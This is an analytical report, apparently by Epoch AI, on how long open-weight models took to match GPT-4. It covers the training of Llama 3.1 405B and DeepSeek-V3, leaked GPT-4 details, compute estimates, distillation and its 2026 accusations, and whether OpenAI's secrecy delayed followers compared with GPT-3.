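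Some open models from the period have no ECI score, including Nemotron-4 340B, which the chip company Nvidia released on 14 June 2024. Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, using about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. If it had matched GPT-4, the longer figure would fall to 15 months.

Nemotron probably didn't reach GPT-4's level. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the pre-trained Nemotron scored 81.1% on MMLU and 57.3% on HumanEval, below GPT-4's 86.4% and 67.0%. The finished Nemotron scored 73.2% on HumanEval, above GPT-4's published score, but its 82.6% on MMLU was still lower.

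The 16-month figure also does not depend on Meta's decision to release its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, because Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for non-commercial use one day later, on 24 July 2024. Mistral Large 2 scored 127.6, again above the March version of GPT-4.

### How Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is still the best-documented attempt to match GPT-4, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers nearly everything that OpenAI left out except the list of data sources. Meta pre-trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, the usual formula gives

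6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure Meta reported. It is nearly 50 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model and about 1.8 times the central estimate for GPT-4.

Meta kept the design simple. It chose a dense transformer, in which the model uses every parameter for every token, over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. The network has 126 layers, each 16,384 units wide, and differs from Llama 2 only in small ways. Meta attributes the improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to the larger scale.

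Much of the work therefore went into preparing the training text. Meta removed duplicate pages, near-duplicate documents and lines repeated across many pages. Removing repeated lines also deleted some good text, but it improved results overall in tests. Meta then used Llama 2 to classify a sample of web pages by quality, and trained a smaller, cheaper model on those classifications to filter the whole collection. The final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta chose these proportions by training small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict how a large model would perform.

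The training run used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each performed about 400 trillion operations per second in the main stage, roughly 40% of its maximum. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 67 days without a break, or about 26 million chip-hours.

Over one 54-day period, the training job stopped 466 times, an average of more than eight times a day, and 419 of the stops were unplanned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned stops. All the chips work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart. Meta's software handled nearly all of the stops automatically, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

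Training went smoothly, with few sudden jumps in the loss, and Meta never had to intervene to save the run. Near the end, Meta trained the model on increasingly long passages, which raised the amount of text it could process at once from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Post-training took six rounds. In each one, people compared pairs of answers, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. The latest version of Llama then wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the answer the reward model scored highest. Each round ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for GPT-4, but found that DPO needed less compute at this size and produced a model that followed instructions better.

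### Llama 3.1 405B against GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Meta compared its model with GPT-4 twice, before and after post-training, and the results differ. The first comparison is between the pre-trained Llama and the GPT-4 scores OpenAI published in 2023. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

| Test | GPT-4, 2023 scores (%) | Pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86.4 | 85.2 |
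| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 ± 7.2 | 61.0 ± 7.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 ± 1.5 | 89.0 ± 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 96.3 ± 1.1 | 96.1 ± 1.1 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 87.5 ± 1.5 | 82.2 ± 1.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 84.8 ± 0.7 |

GPT-4 scored higher on five of the six tests, though most of the differences are small or uncertain. The mathematics result also overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI had mixed GSM8K's training questions into its pre-training data. Meta tested adding such questions late in training and found that they raised the GSM8K score of its 8-billion-parameter model by 24% but hardly affected that of its largest model. It left them out of the data it finally used for that stage. Overall, the pre-trained Llama was roughly level with GPT-4, which had finished training almost two years earlier and had probably used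 less compute.

After post-training, Llama was clearly ahead of those 2023 scores on several of the same tests. It reached 87.3% on MMLU, 89.0% on HumanEval and 96.8% on GSM8K, though differences in how the questions were asked may explain part of the rise. For its second comparison, Meta chose newer models, GPT-4o and a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B (%) | GPT-4, January 2024 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
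|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, without worked examples | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 |

Of the 16 results in Meta's main comparison, Llama beat the January 2024 GPT-4 on 14, tied on one and lost on one. Against GPT-4o, it won nine and lost seven, often by less than a point. That fits the ECI, where Llama and the first version of GPT-4o are almost equal. Meta was also fair to its rivals, using the better of the published score and its own measurement wherever it had both.

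A more serious doubt is whether the test questions were in Llama's training data. Meta searched that data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in the tests. For MMLU, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, it found so much overlap that it could not estimate the effect on the scores. The mathematics results look more reliable. Meta flagged 41% of the GSM8K questions but estimated that the overlap had added only 1.3 points to the score. On MATH, it found almost no overlap and no benefit.

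Meta also asked people which answers they preferred, using about 7,000 prompts that it kept from the teams building the model. Most of the prompts were hard, and they covered coding, reasoning and conversation in four languages. A model won only if the rater called its answer "better" or "much better", so slight preferences did not count. Llama did about as well as the January 2024 GPT-4. It did better on coding and reasoning over several turns, and worse on prompts in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Its results against GPT-4o were mixed.

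A separate trial with 2,000 prompts tested how well the models could write and run code as part of an answer. Raters preferred Llama to GPT-4o for running code and drawing plots, but preferred GPT-4o when the user had uploaded a file. Meta ran all of these trials itself, so they deserve less weight than an outside evaluation. Still, Llama did less well in them than on the benchmarks, where it beat the January 2024 GPT-4 on almost all of them.

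Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own tests on GPQA Diamond. Llama 3.1 405B answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 43% for the first GPT-4 Turbo and 49% for GPT-4o. Llama's lead over the June 2023 GPT-4 is larger than the test's margin of error, unlike its lead over GPT-4o.

### Qwen2.5 72B and the count in November 2024

Llama 3.1 405B led other open models for less than two months. Alibaba then released Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 129.4 on the ECI, a third of a point higher and level with all three versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released between May and November 2024. Epoch AI's compute figure implies about 18 trillion training tokens, more than Meta had used, but the model is less than a fifth of the size, so training it took only about a fifth of the compute. It was also far easier to run, because its weights take up less than a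 fifth of the memory at the same precision.

At that point, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (November 2024), the study behind the 16-month figure that *TIME* reported. The ECI did not exist yet, so for each benchmark they measured the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model matching it. These lags ranged from 5 to 22 months.

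The range is that wide because the lag depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, Llama 3.1 405B passed Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus less than five months after Opus came out. On MMLU, open models took much longer to pass GPT-4's original score of 86.4%. A single average would hide that open models caught up quickly on some skills and slowly on others.

Cottier and colleagues also measured how long open developers took to match the training compute of the largest closed runs, and estimated a lag of about 15 months. Llama 3.1 405B fitted this pattern, since it was released 16 months after GPT-4 and was the first open model to exceed the central estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

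That part of the finding depends on GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI never published. If the true figure is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, Nemotron-4 340B had already passed it in June 2024, and Llama 3 70B had nearly reached it in April. If the figure is at the top, even Llama 3.1 405B used less compute than GPT-4.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because open models' lag in training compute and their lag in performance soon diverged. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, no open model with a compute estimate had used more training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, yet the best open score had risen by more than 22 points since then.

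### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024, within two months of the study. It scored 133.1, four points above Llama 3.1 405B and seven above the original GPT-4. The bottom of its confidence interval is more than four points above GPT-4's score, but GPT-4's interval is wide, and its top is slightly above DeepSeek-V3's score.

Unlike Meta, DeepSeek chose a very sparse mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised experts, from which the network selects eight for each token, plus one expert that always runs. The model has more parameters in total than Llama 3.1 405B but uses less than a tenth as many for each token.

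DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Meta used. Putting the active parameters into the formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute and about a sixth of the central estimate for GPT-4's. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. According to its technical report, the whole run took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

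By then, GPT-4 was no longer the best model. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on the index than every version of GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it was about a point behind the October version of Sonnet and almost ten points behind o1, a model OpenAI had released nine days earlier and trained to reason at length before answering.

DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less training compute than Falcon-180B had 15 months earlier but scored 22 points higher, which shows how much open developers had learned since 2023.

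## What followers could learn without the report

OpenAI never published the facts missing from its report, but Meta and DeepSeek had other sources of information and reached GPT-4's level. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a supposed description of GPT-4 had been circulating online for most of a year. Older papers covered most of the methods in that description, and anyone with an account could query GPT-4 itself.

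### The leaks of 2023

Ten days after the launch, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. In June, a larger figure from George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving car start-up, replaced it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), Hotz said that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts made of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. His source is unclear. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing such information privately. Chintala worked at Meta, so at least one senior engineer there knew of the rumour 13 months before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

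Three weeks later the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much longer account. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, said they had gathered it from "many sources", none of whom they named, and put the details behind a paywall. Somebody copied the details to Twitter and a text-sharing site almost at once. The Decoder listed the main points the next day:

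- about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers
- 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token
- about 13 trillion training tokens, covering text and code
- a training cost of about $63 million
- a separate component for images, which OpenAI added and then trained on about 2 trillion further tokens.

The two accounts agree on the total, since 8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion both come to nearly 1.8 trillion parameters, but they disagree on the number of experts. Hotz's version also includes the number 16, but as the number of rounds in which GPT-4 supposedly improves each answer. This looks like one rumour that changed as people repeated it, so the agreement on size is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

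At least one leaked detail is probably wrong. The list of data sources includes RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web pages that the Technology Innovation Institute published in June 2023, ten months after GPT-4 finished training. Somebody may have miscopied the text, or SemiAnalysis may have been comparing datasets rather than naming the ones OpenAI used. Either way, the claims about data deserve less trust than the claims about size, because the list also includes speculation about Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and textbooks.

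Patel and Wong made one argument for the mixture of experts that readers could check. A dense model has to load all its parameters from memory to write each token. They calculated that even on a server with eight H100 chips, a dense model with a trillion parameters could not produce 33 tokens a second, a speed sufficient for the fastest readers. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at normal reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. So if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, it could not be using all of them for every token. The parameter count still came from informants, but any customer could measure the speed and look up the price.

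### Jensen Huang's 1.8 trillion

The remark people most often cite as confirmation came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a March 2024 speech. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reports that he said GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and needed several trillion tokens of training. But AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (2024), written during the speech, gives 1.8 trillion parameters as the size of the largest current model, without naming GPT-4. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) explains that Nvidia called the model "GPT-MoE" and that many people took this to mean GPT-4.

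Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used, so Huang was in a good position to know. He could also have been repeating a number that had been public for eight months.

Huang's figure for training such a model was 30 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, but the match may be a coincidence. Six operations per parameter per token, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens, gives the same total. If Nvidia calculated it that way, it treated every parameter as active and used far fewer tokens than the leak claimed.

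OpenAI has confirmed none of this. When it released the gpt-oss models in 2025, it did describe their mixture-of-experts design in detail, including the larger model's 5.1 billion active parameters. But it said the models build on the architectures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and did not name GPT-4 as a predecessor.

### Estimates of the training compute

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes from the training hardware and the length of the run. The method multiplies four numbers:

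compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs and has to assume a value when a developer reports none. According to Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's collection of the leaked figures, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the usual number format for training, so at full speed the cluster would have done about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is a third of that, which implies a utilisation near the bottom of the usual range.

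The leaked parameter and token counts give nearly the same result. Klu gives a leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing this by six and by 13 trillion tokens gives about 276 billion active parameters. Two experts account for 222 billion of them, and the other 54 billion or so would be in the parts of the network that every token passes through. The leaked numbers are consistent with each other, which makes it less likely that somebody invented them carelessly.

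However, it does not make Epoch AI's estimate an independent check. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives Epoch AI's figure for the length of the run as 90 to 100 days, exactly the leaked range. Both the duration and the total are so close to the leak that the estimate may well restate the same information. Epoch AI's database labels the estimate "Likely", which Epoch AI defines as accurate to within a factor of ten, although the interval it gives for GPT-4 is much narrower.

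At least one rival behaved as if it knew how much compute GPT-4 had used. In March 2024 the start-up Inflection said it had trained its new model, Inflection-2.5, with 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. If the newer model used at least as much as the previous one, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ or more. Inflection may have had inside knowledge or trusted the leak.

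Outsiders can also estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, without any leak. Epoch AI did this for several other closed models, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute it knew. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one test it put Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and it overestimated DeepSeek-V2 more than fourfold. A company that publishes its scores therefore also reveals roughly how much compute it used. But the method only works if other developers have disclosed their compute, and in March 2023 there was no open model of comparable size to calibrate it.

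### Papers from before GPT-4

Much of the training method that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report was already public. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues explained how to divide a compute budget between model parameters and training tokens.

OpenAI had described its post-training method the same month in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The method's three stages are the first three in the GPT-4 system card, and the paper gives the quantities that the card leaves out. OpenAI hired about 40 people and used roughly 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A follower who read the paper in 2022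 knew that post-training was worth doing and that a small company could afford the labour.

Mixtures of experts were older still, going back nearly 30 years according to The Decoder. Google researchers had published two very large examples in 2021. The Switch Transformer had up to 1.6 trillion parameters and sent each token to a single expert. GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters and sent each token to two of 64 experts, using about 97 billion parameters for each. GPT-4, as the leaks describe it, closely resembles GLaM but has fewer and much larger experts.

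Someone who followed this literature could have guessed the design. Seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Patel (2023) described the techniques it would use in *The AI Brick Wall*, which argued that dense models were becoming too expensive to enlarge. He may already have had sources, since Patel and Wong later wrote that the article had revealed the outline of what OpenAI was doing.

Followers could not learn from the papers whether the pieces would still work together at GPT-4's scale. GLaM used far less compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used, and sparse models had a reputation for unstable training. Meta had both the papers and the rumour by 2024, when it chose a dense design and gave stability as its reason.

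### Knowing that it could be done

Before March 2023, a company considering spending tens of millions of dollars on one training run had to allow for the possibility that the result would be only slightly better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's release removed some of that uncertainty by showing that a transformer trained on text could pass a simulated bar exam. OpenAI could not have sold the model without revealing this.

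In a later interview covered by Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said that "just finding out someone else did something" makes it immensely easier to do. His colleague Alex Paino, who led part of the training of the later GPT-4.5, thought that five to ten people could now rebuild GPT-4, compared with the more than 280 credited in the GPT-4 report.

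Paino's estimate is weak evidence of what an outside team would need, because his example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained with a small team using methods from the GPT-4.5 project. That team could draw on OpenAI's code, data and past mistakes. Selsam's point applies more directly to rivals.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a similar case. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories released reasoning models within months of it, some with several times less training compute, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. Cloutier and colleagues consider this normal. They write that other companies identify, reverse-engineer and copy a leading company's advance, and that nothing stays secret forever, especially with distillation.

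Followers still have to work out which of many plausible methods produced the result and then do their own training run, which takes three months in Epoch AI's illustration. The leader keeps making progress during that time.

### Learning from GPT-4's answers

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, but developers did so anyway. The practice began the day before GPT-4 came out, when a Stanford team released Alpaca, a small LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. In April 2023, *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng et al., Microsoft) trained LLaMA on GPT-4's answers to the same instructions. Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, at a cost of about $300. Its developers used GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT's.

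If that had been a fair measure, withholding the training details would hardly have mattered. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge, programming and reasoning, however, the imitation models closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied data covered heavily. They matched ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Starting from a stronger base model helped far more than collecting more answers.

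Later results were much better, at least for reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI compares the fine-tuned models with R1 on MATH, GPQA and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
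| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of the teacher's score on GPQA, where guessing earns about 25%. These results support a weaker form of the 2023 finding. A student can learn a way of working through problems from a moderate number of examples, but it seems to need size and pre-training of its own to match the teacher's knowledge.

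The R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times what Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023. The examples also included the reasoning behind each answer, and the Qwen models had much better pre-training than the first LLaMA.

The compute saved by distillation is hard to estimate. For the R1 students, Epoch AI found that it reduced compute several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but distrusted the result because the two figures were so far apart. Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, do only slightly worse than the originals on many tests, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini just 56% of the time. From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that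 distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably less than tenfold.

Distillation is more worthwhile for a follower than for the leader, because someone else has already trained the follower's teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study of distillation in the strict sense, found that a developer that needs only one student and must also train the teacher should generally train the student in the ordinary way instead. It also found that better teachers generally produce better students, but only until the teacher gets too far ahead of what the student can learn.

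Distillation has other limits. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. They also can't learn everything from a teacher's text, because strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A company can also prevent others from distilling its best model by not releasing it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said in 2026 that he knew of no good measurement of how much distillation narrows the gap between leaders and followers.

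### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, American companies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

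The three companies collected very different numbers of exchanges. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures as more than 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, a guess Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax collected over 100 billion tokens, which would be enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to train the Qwen models on R1's outputs. On these numbers, copying Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though the exchanges could have been valuable because they targeted reasoning.

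DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge involving OpenAI. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which by then contained plenty of AI-generated text.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. There is little independent evidence. Some researchers look for words and phrases that one model overuses and another seems to have inherited. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Anthropic does not object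 to distillation itself, and says that leading laboratories routinely use it on their own models.

All of this concerns models much later than GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B, the first open model to match GPT-4, seems to have learned little from GPT-4's answers, because Meta fine-tuned it largely on the best of Llama's own answers.

### People who changed employers

A researcher who leaves a company can't legally take its code, but they still know which experiments failed. Epoch AI counts staff moves, such as those from OpenAI to Mistral, and gossip among the main ways that methods spread. Chintala's remark about the rumour suggests that people at Meta could learn the outline of GPT-4's design through gossip alone.

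Epoch AI doubts that this favours followers overall. The richest companies hire from everyone else, including universities, and they can read the papers that open developers publish. One economic study of such effects across industries found that when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rose by 2–3%. That benefit is far too small to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

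However, the argument is about the balance between rich and poor companies. For the secrecy of one model, it matters only that some of the people who knew its details later worked elsewhere. Nobody has published how many did.

### What stayed secret

The leaks and estimates cover some of the items that OpenAI withheld much better than others.

| Withheld item | What reached the public | How secret it remained |
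|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1.8 trillion parameters | Leaked, unconfirmed |
| Architecture | Mixture of experts, 120 layers, two experts per token | Leaked, unconfirmed |
| Hardware | About 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days | Leaked, unconfirmed |
| Training compute | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimated, probably within a factor of three |
| Number of training tokens | About 13 trillion | Leaked, unconfirmed |
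| Data sources, proportions and filtering | A few names, at least one of them doubtful | Mostly secret |
| Pre-training settings | A batch size that rose to 60 million tokens, and little else | Mostly secret |
| Post-training | An outline from OpenAI, with quantities for an earlier model | Method public, data secret |

The details that leaked, such as the parameter count, were short enough for one person to remember and repeat. A data pipeline consists of thousands of small decisions, most of them written only in code, so an informant would have had to steal files to pass it on. OpenAI was therefore able to keep the dataset secret, probably the most useful thing it withheld, even though less useful numbers leaked.

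A leaked number is also less useful than a published one. A team that believed the leak could plan from both a parameter count and a token count, but it would have risked a very expensive training run on an anonymous post. Meta, at least, did not follow the leak on architecture, and it used its own experiments to choose the model's size and data mixture.

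## Whether secrecy lengthened the lag

OpenAI kept its dataset and most of its training settings secret, but that does not mean the secrecy slowed anyone down. Open models took 13 to 16 months to match GPT-4. The question is how much sooner one would have done so if OpenAI's report had been as full as the GPT-3 paper:

effect of secrecy = (actual time to match) − (time to match with a fuller report)

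The second quantity comes from an imagined history, so nobody could observe it. In that history, OpenAI still releases GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, sells access to it, and keeps the weights, code and dataset private. Rivals still learn from the launch that a model this good is possible. The only difference is that the report gives the model's size and design, the number of training tokens, the data mixture with an outline of the filtering, the compute, and settings such as the batch size and learning rate.

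This definition leaves out any effect on how much other companies disclosed. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), an interview recorded before Llama 3 came out, the podcaster Shawn Wang complained that outsiders knew less and less about the big laboratories, and that nobody could properly compare Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude because all three designs were secret. If Google and Anthropic were following OpenAI's example, open developers lost access to several companies' methods, not just OpenAI's. That wider effect is real but much harder to estimate.

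### Closed rivals faced the same omissions

Google and Anthropic are a useful comparison group because they wanted to match GPT-4 as much as Meta did and learned no more from OpenAI's report than Meta did. Google opened Gemini Ultra to paying users on 8 February 2024, almost 11 months after GPT-4's launch, and reported test results at about GPT-4's level. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for later models from both groups. On the same scale, the March version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 and the June version 121.8.

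| Model | Weights | Released | Months after GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (limited preview) | Closed | 15 February 2024 | 11.1 | 127.8 |
| Mistral Large | Closed | 26 February 2024 | 11.5 | 121.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 March 2024 | 11.7 | 127.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 18 April 2024 | 13.2 | 122.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 | 129.1 |

Closed rivals needed 11 to 12 months to catch up with GPT-4, and open models needed two to five months more than the fastest closed rival. Both groups read the same report, so its omissions can't explain that difference. At most, the omissions can explain the first 11 months, which both groups needed.

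The secrecy can't explain all 11 months, because a company with the complete recipe would still have needed time to use it. If the final training run took three months, and post-training and testing took two, that leaves six. A rival also had to secure chips, gather its own data and write software for its own cluster in that time, so six months is a generous upper limit on the effect of the secrecy.

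This reasoning assumes that a missing fact delays every team about equally. The omissions may have hurt small teams more, because a small team has to test data mixtures one after another, while a company with plenty of chips can test many at once. But Meta, which released both open models in the table, was not a small team.

The comparison also depends on how closely a rival had to match GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude Instant scored 120.5 in August 2023, about a point below the June version of GPT-4 and well within the margin of error. If a score that close counts as a match, one closed rival caught up in five months, which would leave very little delay to attribute to secrecy.

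### GPT-3 and OPT-175B

OpenAI did publish GPT-3's details, yet open models took longer to match it than to match GPT-4. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, counts 23 months from the GPT-3 paper of May 2020 to Meta's OPT-175B, the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could obtain. The lag for GPT-4 was seven to ten months shorter, although OpenAI withheld its training details and used roughly 67 times as much compute to train it.

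The true lag for GPT-3 may be even longer than 23 months. *OPT* (2022) describes its full-sized model as comparable to GPT-3, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer class the model as a successful replication. In November 2022, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and available for anyone to download immediately.

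Few people were probably trying to catch up, which would explain the longer lag better than the idea that publishing the details slowed followers down. The same project puts Meta's work on OPT-175B at 78 days, including 33 days for the final training run. Most of the 23 months had therefore passed before Meta started, when there was no project for a more detailed paper to speed up.

Waiting also made replicating GPT-3 much cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or about $49 million and $6 million with experiments and failed attempts included. Newer chips explain part of the drop, since Nvidia's A100 can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Free software for training large models had also improved.

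By the time GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT had changed the incentives. Investors were funding new AI companies, large companies were buying chips in bulk, and managers were already convinced that language models were worth the money. Any of these changes could easily outweigh the effect of missing technical details. The 23-month lag therefore shows that disclosure is not enough to ensure a quick match, but it doesn't show that disclosure is useless.

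In the case studies, compute was the main obstacle for GPT-3's followers, and a lack of skilled staff was the second. Data and algorithmic insights were not significant bottlenecks, partly because most of the insights had become public, so hiding them might still have slowed the followers. Cottier estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. But much of what those papers showed was that scaling up worked, and GPT-4's launch showed rivals the same thing without revealing how the model was built.

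The project's estimates for the training recipe are smaller. Publishing all the training settings of a GPT-3-like model would save a follower about 8% of its total compute (90% interval 1–20%). The volunteer group EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings for its own 20-billion-parameter model, which probably saved it about two weeks. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have saved two months but Meta only two weeks, because Meta had more experienced engineers. These figures are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but they support the idea that secrecy delays weaker teams more, and a company like Meta only a little.

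A published recipe can also lead developers to use more compute than they need. OPT-175B copied GPT-3's size, but according to Rethink Priorities, a developer following the Chinchilla rule could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

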